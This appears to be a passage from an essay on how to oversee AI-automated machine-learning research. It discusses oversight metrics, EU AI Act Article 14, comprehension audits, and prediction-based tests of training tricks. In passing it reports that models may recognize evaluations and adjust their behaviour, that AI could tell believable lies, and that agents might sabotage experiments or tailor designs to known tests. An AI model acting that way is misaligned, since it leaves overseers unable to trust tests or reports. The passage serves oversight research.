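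In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) measure the organization instead of examining individuals. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by helping with the checking.

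Nobody can measure the gap exactly, so they propose 14 indirect metrics, several of which bear on AI-found designs:

- how researchers divide their time between doing research and reviewing AI output
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval
- how often a company's checks catch an AI system that someone has told to sabotage an experiment
- how many AI-generated outputs turn out to have defects, how long it takes to find them, and what kind of review they had

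The last of these comes closest to measuring the gap itself, but it can mislead. Suppose 10% of outputs have defects. A careful company that finds half of them reports a defect rate of 5%, while a careless one that finds a fifth reports 2% and looks better. The sabotage test avoids this problem because the testers know how many faults they planted, but it can't show how often an AI system would attempt sabotage unprompted. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. None of the metrics would prove that any particular person understands a design.

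European law requires something more modest. Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as those that identify people at a distance by their faces. In the amended text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

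All of this applies while the system is in use. An overseer has to know when a face-recognition system makes mistakes, but not whether its developers trained it with warmup. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market, so it rarely affects the choice of training recipe. It is less clear how far the exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally, for example to help build the next one.

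Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable understanding but doesn't say how to demonstrate that understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar rules that are even less specific.

| Proposal | Whose understanding | What counts as proof | Main weakness |
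|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | The team behind a contribution | Unaided answers to follow-up questions at short notice | Untried; the standard for root causes falls if the industry's knowledge does |
| Cognitive Integrity Threshold | The person who signs off | Diagnosing faults and rebuilding the reasoning without AI | Nobody has measured the threshold |
| Oversight metrics | The organization as a whole | None directly; caught sabotage and few defects are indirect evidence | Poor checking can make the defect rate look good |
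| Article 14 | Overseers of a high-risk system in use | A design that enables people to understand the system | Largely exempts research |

None of the four demands a causal explanation of why a training method works.

### The five levels applied to three human tricks

A regulator could also require one of the five levels of understanding and refuse every design that doesn't meet it. Batch normalization, warmup and branch scaling show what effect each requirement would have had.

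| Demand | Batch normalization, 2015 | Warmup, 2017 | Branch scaling, 2016 | Cost of refusing until the demand is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |
| Replicated by another team | Not yet | Pass | Doubtful: few networks | Probably months |
| Bounded | Fail | Partial pass: its inventors knew that very large minibatches fail | Fail | Weeks of extra experiments |
| Explained | Fail, though it came with an explanation | Fail | Fail | 3, 7 and 4 years |
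| Derivable | Fail | Fail | Fail | The first two would still be waiting; branch scaling would have waited at least 7 years |

The years of delay didn't affect every network equally. Without batch normalization, the 2015 image classifier needed more than twice as many training steps, and Bjorck and colleagues' 110-layer network needed about 15 times as many passes through the data.

Refusing to use warmup would have done less harm than the famous cut in training time from 29 hours to one suggests. Goyal and colleagues could still train on minibatches of 8,192 pictures without warmup, but the error was 1.1 percentage points higher. Refusing only branch multipliers would have done the least harm, since most residual networks trained well without them because batch normalization was already keeping the branches small.

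If a regulator had refused both batch normalization and branch multipliers, however, the harm would have been far greater than refusing each one alone would suggest. In De and Smith's experiments, 100-layer networks with neither trick failed to train. Because designs can interact in this way, a regulator who estimates the harm from refusing each one separately can badly underestimate the total.

Of the demands in the table, the one for known limits looks the most worthwhile. It would have caused little delay, and tests with tiny minibatches would have exposed batch normalization's worst weakness about three years earlier. But nobody can know all of a design's limits, so whoever sets the demand has to specify which tests are enough. One workable rule is to test the method with each quantity in its formula set well outside its usual range. These quantities include the minibatch size for batch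 normalization and the number of layers for a fixed branch multiplier.

### Asking for predictions instead of explanations

A wrong explanation can meet the requirement in the fourth row of the table unless the examiner also insists on tests. An examiner who asked in 2015 why batch normalization works would have been told that it reduces internal covariate shift, with a definition, an argument and a graph. Without tests, the method would have passed on that wrong explanation. The branch multiplier came with no explanation and would have failed. Such a requirement encourages teams to produce an explanation whether or not it is right.

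AI systems make this worse because they can write plausible explanations in any quantity. Lin and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which an explanation is used to persuade people instead of helping them find errors. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that an advanced AI could tell people highly believable lies, tailored to what it knows about them. It also says that people could in principle rewrite a neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which they could read but not understand.

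Asking for predictions that could fail is safer. The team writes down in advance a change that should remove the gain and a setting in which the design should stop working, and someone else then runs both experiments. Santurkar and colleagues' noise experiment tested the 2015 theory of batch normalization in this way, and the theory failed.

A prediction tests an explanation only if some rival explanation predicts something else. Ioffe and Szegedy expected batch normalization to help train networks that use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The function's slope is 0.25 at x = 0 but only 0.007 at x = 5, so a unit whose values drift far from zero almost stops learning. Batch normalization did make such networks trainable. We would expect that result if it works by keeping distributions stable, but also if it only keeps the values close to zero while the distributions change in other respects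 from step to step.

The attention multiplier that Karpathy's agent added is a good candidate for this treatment. If attention was too diffuse without it, as Karpathy thought, the best multiplier should rise as texts get longer. In the earlier example, a multiplier of 1.5 kept 29% of the attention on the relevant word among 999 irrelevant ones. With 9,999 irrelevant words, keeping the same share takes a multiplier of about 2.1. Training might adjust the network in other ways that weaken the effect, but if the best multiplier didn't rise at all, there would be good reason to doubt Karpathy's diagnosis.

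A failed prediction discredits the explanation of a design, but the design may still work. People should no longer rely on that explanation in situations they haven't tested, such as a much larger model. A sensible rule would therefore let a team keep using the design where tests support it, and require new tests before the team uses it anywhere else.

### Objections to using the human record

One objection to this baseline is that past carelessness doesn't justify present carelessness. That is true, and the record of successful tricks can't show that unexplained methods are usually safe. But it can show which demands for explanation would have helped.

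The history of handwashing supports both sides. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Doctors' earlier habits had been deadly, but many doctors still rejected handwashing, partly because his explanation didn't fit the medical theories of the time. Their demand for a satisfactory explanation slowed its spread.

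A stronger objection is that more is at stake now. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI research speeds up, a single decision to develop the next model could increase ability much more than it does today. A fault in a model that does research could also spread to its successors.

Higher stakes justify more expensive checks. Suppose a test delays a design by a month at a cost of $1 million, and has a one in 100 chance of catching a serious fault. The test pays for itself if the fault would cost more than $100 million. High stakes also mean that people have to test a design's limits before using it. Users discovered many of batch normalization's limits by running into them, which is acceptable only if failures do little harm.

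People don't necessarily have to wait for a full explanation before using a design. They would have waited seven years to use warmup, and an untested explanation wouldn't have protected them. But a tested explanation is worth more when the stakes are high, because it can reveal failures that nobody would think to test for.

Companies that ignore strict demands may also overtake those that comply. Evading a four-year wait for an explanation would put a company four years ahead of its rivals, whereas skipping two weeks of experiments would gain it only two weeks and might leave a fault undetected. Demands that take less time are therefore easier to sustain under competition. A pilot that takes 150 hours of staff time is a very small demand by that measure, though a pause after a failed audit could set a company back much further. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy is an outside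 mandate that binds all competitors.

They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give independent evaluators extensive access, so these companies have already accepted part of the burden of an audit. Neither agreement includes testing what the staff understand. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to fail it.

Other critics would skip understanding and test how the finished system behaves. Doctors rely on such tests for drugs like metformin, and most of the evidence for tricks found by people was of the same kind. Behavioral tests are necessary, but someone has to choose them, and understanding the design helps. The need to test small minibatches is clear from batch normalization's formula but not from accuracy figures at ordinary sizes. In the fictional audit, the automatic tests passed because nobody had thought to test a run that stopped early.

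A finished model's behavior can also mislead testers. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that leading models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. Tests may then make a model seem better behaved than it is. A training recipe can't adjust itself to a test, but an agent proposing recipes can tailor them to tests it knows about. So in many cases people can rely on testing instead of an explanation, but they still need to know what the design does and who chose the tests.

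### Demands on each design and on the research process

A rule might require, for every design, that someone be able to state what it does, that another team reproduce the gain, or that the gain hold on data the search never used. Other rules apply to how a company does research, such as requirements to keep complete records of agents' attempts, which can expose lucky runs, or to limit what agents may do without approval. A comprehension audit questions people about individual designs, but when the designs are sampled at random, its main purpose is to judge the research process.

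The proposed pilot works out at about 45 hours of auditors' time per audit. At that rate, a company would need 11 or 12 full-time auditors to audit every one of 500 contributions a year, which a large company could afford, but more than 1,100 to audit 50,000. Auditing a sample of 17 per quarter would take one or two full-time auditors in either case, because the sample size doesn't depend on the total number of contributions.

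Sampling is much less likely to catch a single bad design. If one contribution among 500 contains a hidden flaw, 17 random audits have a 3.4% chance of including it, and the auditors might still miss the flaw. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they offer little protection against sabotage. Tests that every design must pass protect better against sabotage, as long as the system that proposed the design didn't also write the tests.

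On the other hand, some problems are visible only across many pieces of work. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. Their charts summarize the first 103 papers and are meant to direct human readers to the right ones, not to replace those readers. Someone who reads one paper may notice a weak comparison with earlier methods, but the charts show that this fault and missing statistical checks are especially common among the low-scoring papers. Both the scores and the criticisms came from an automated reviewer, so the charts can miss any fault that the reviewer misses.

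Companies can combine the two approaches by examining some designs individually when a lot depends on them. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose part of their sample by importance instead of at random. An obvious choice is a recipe for training the model that will propose the next recipes.
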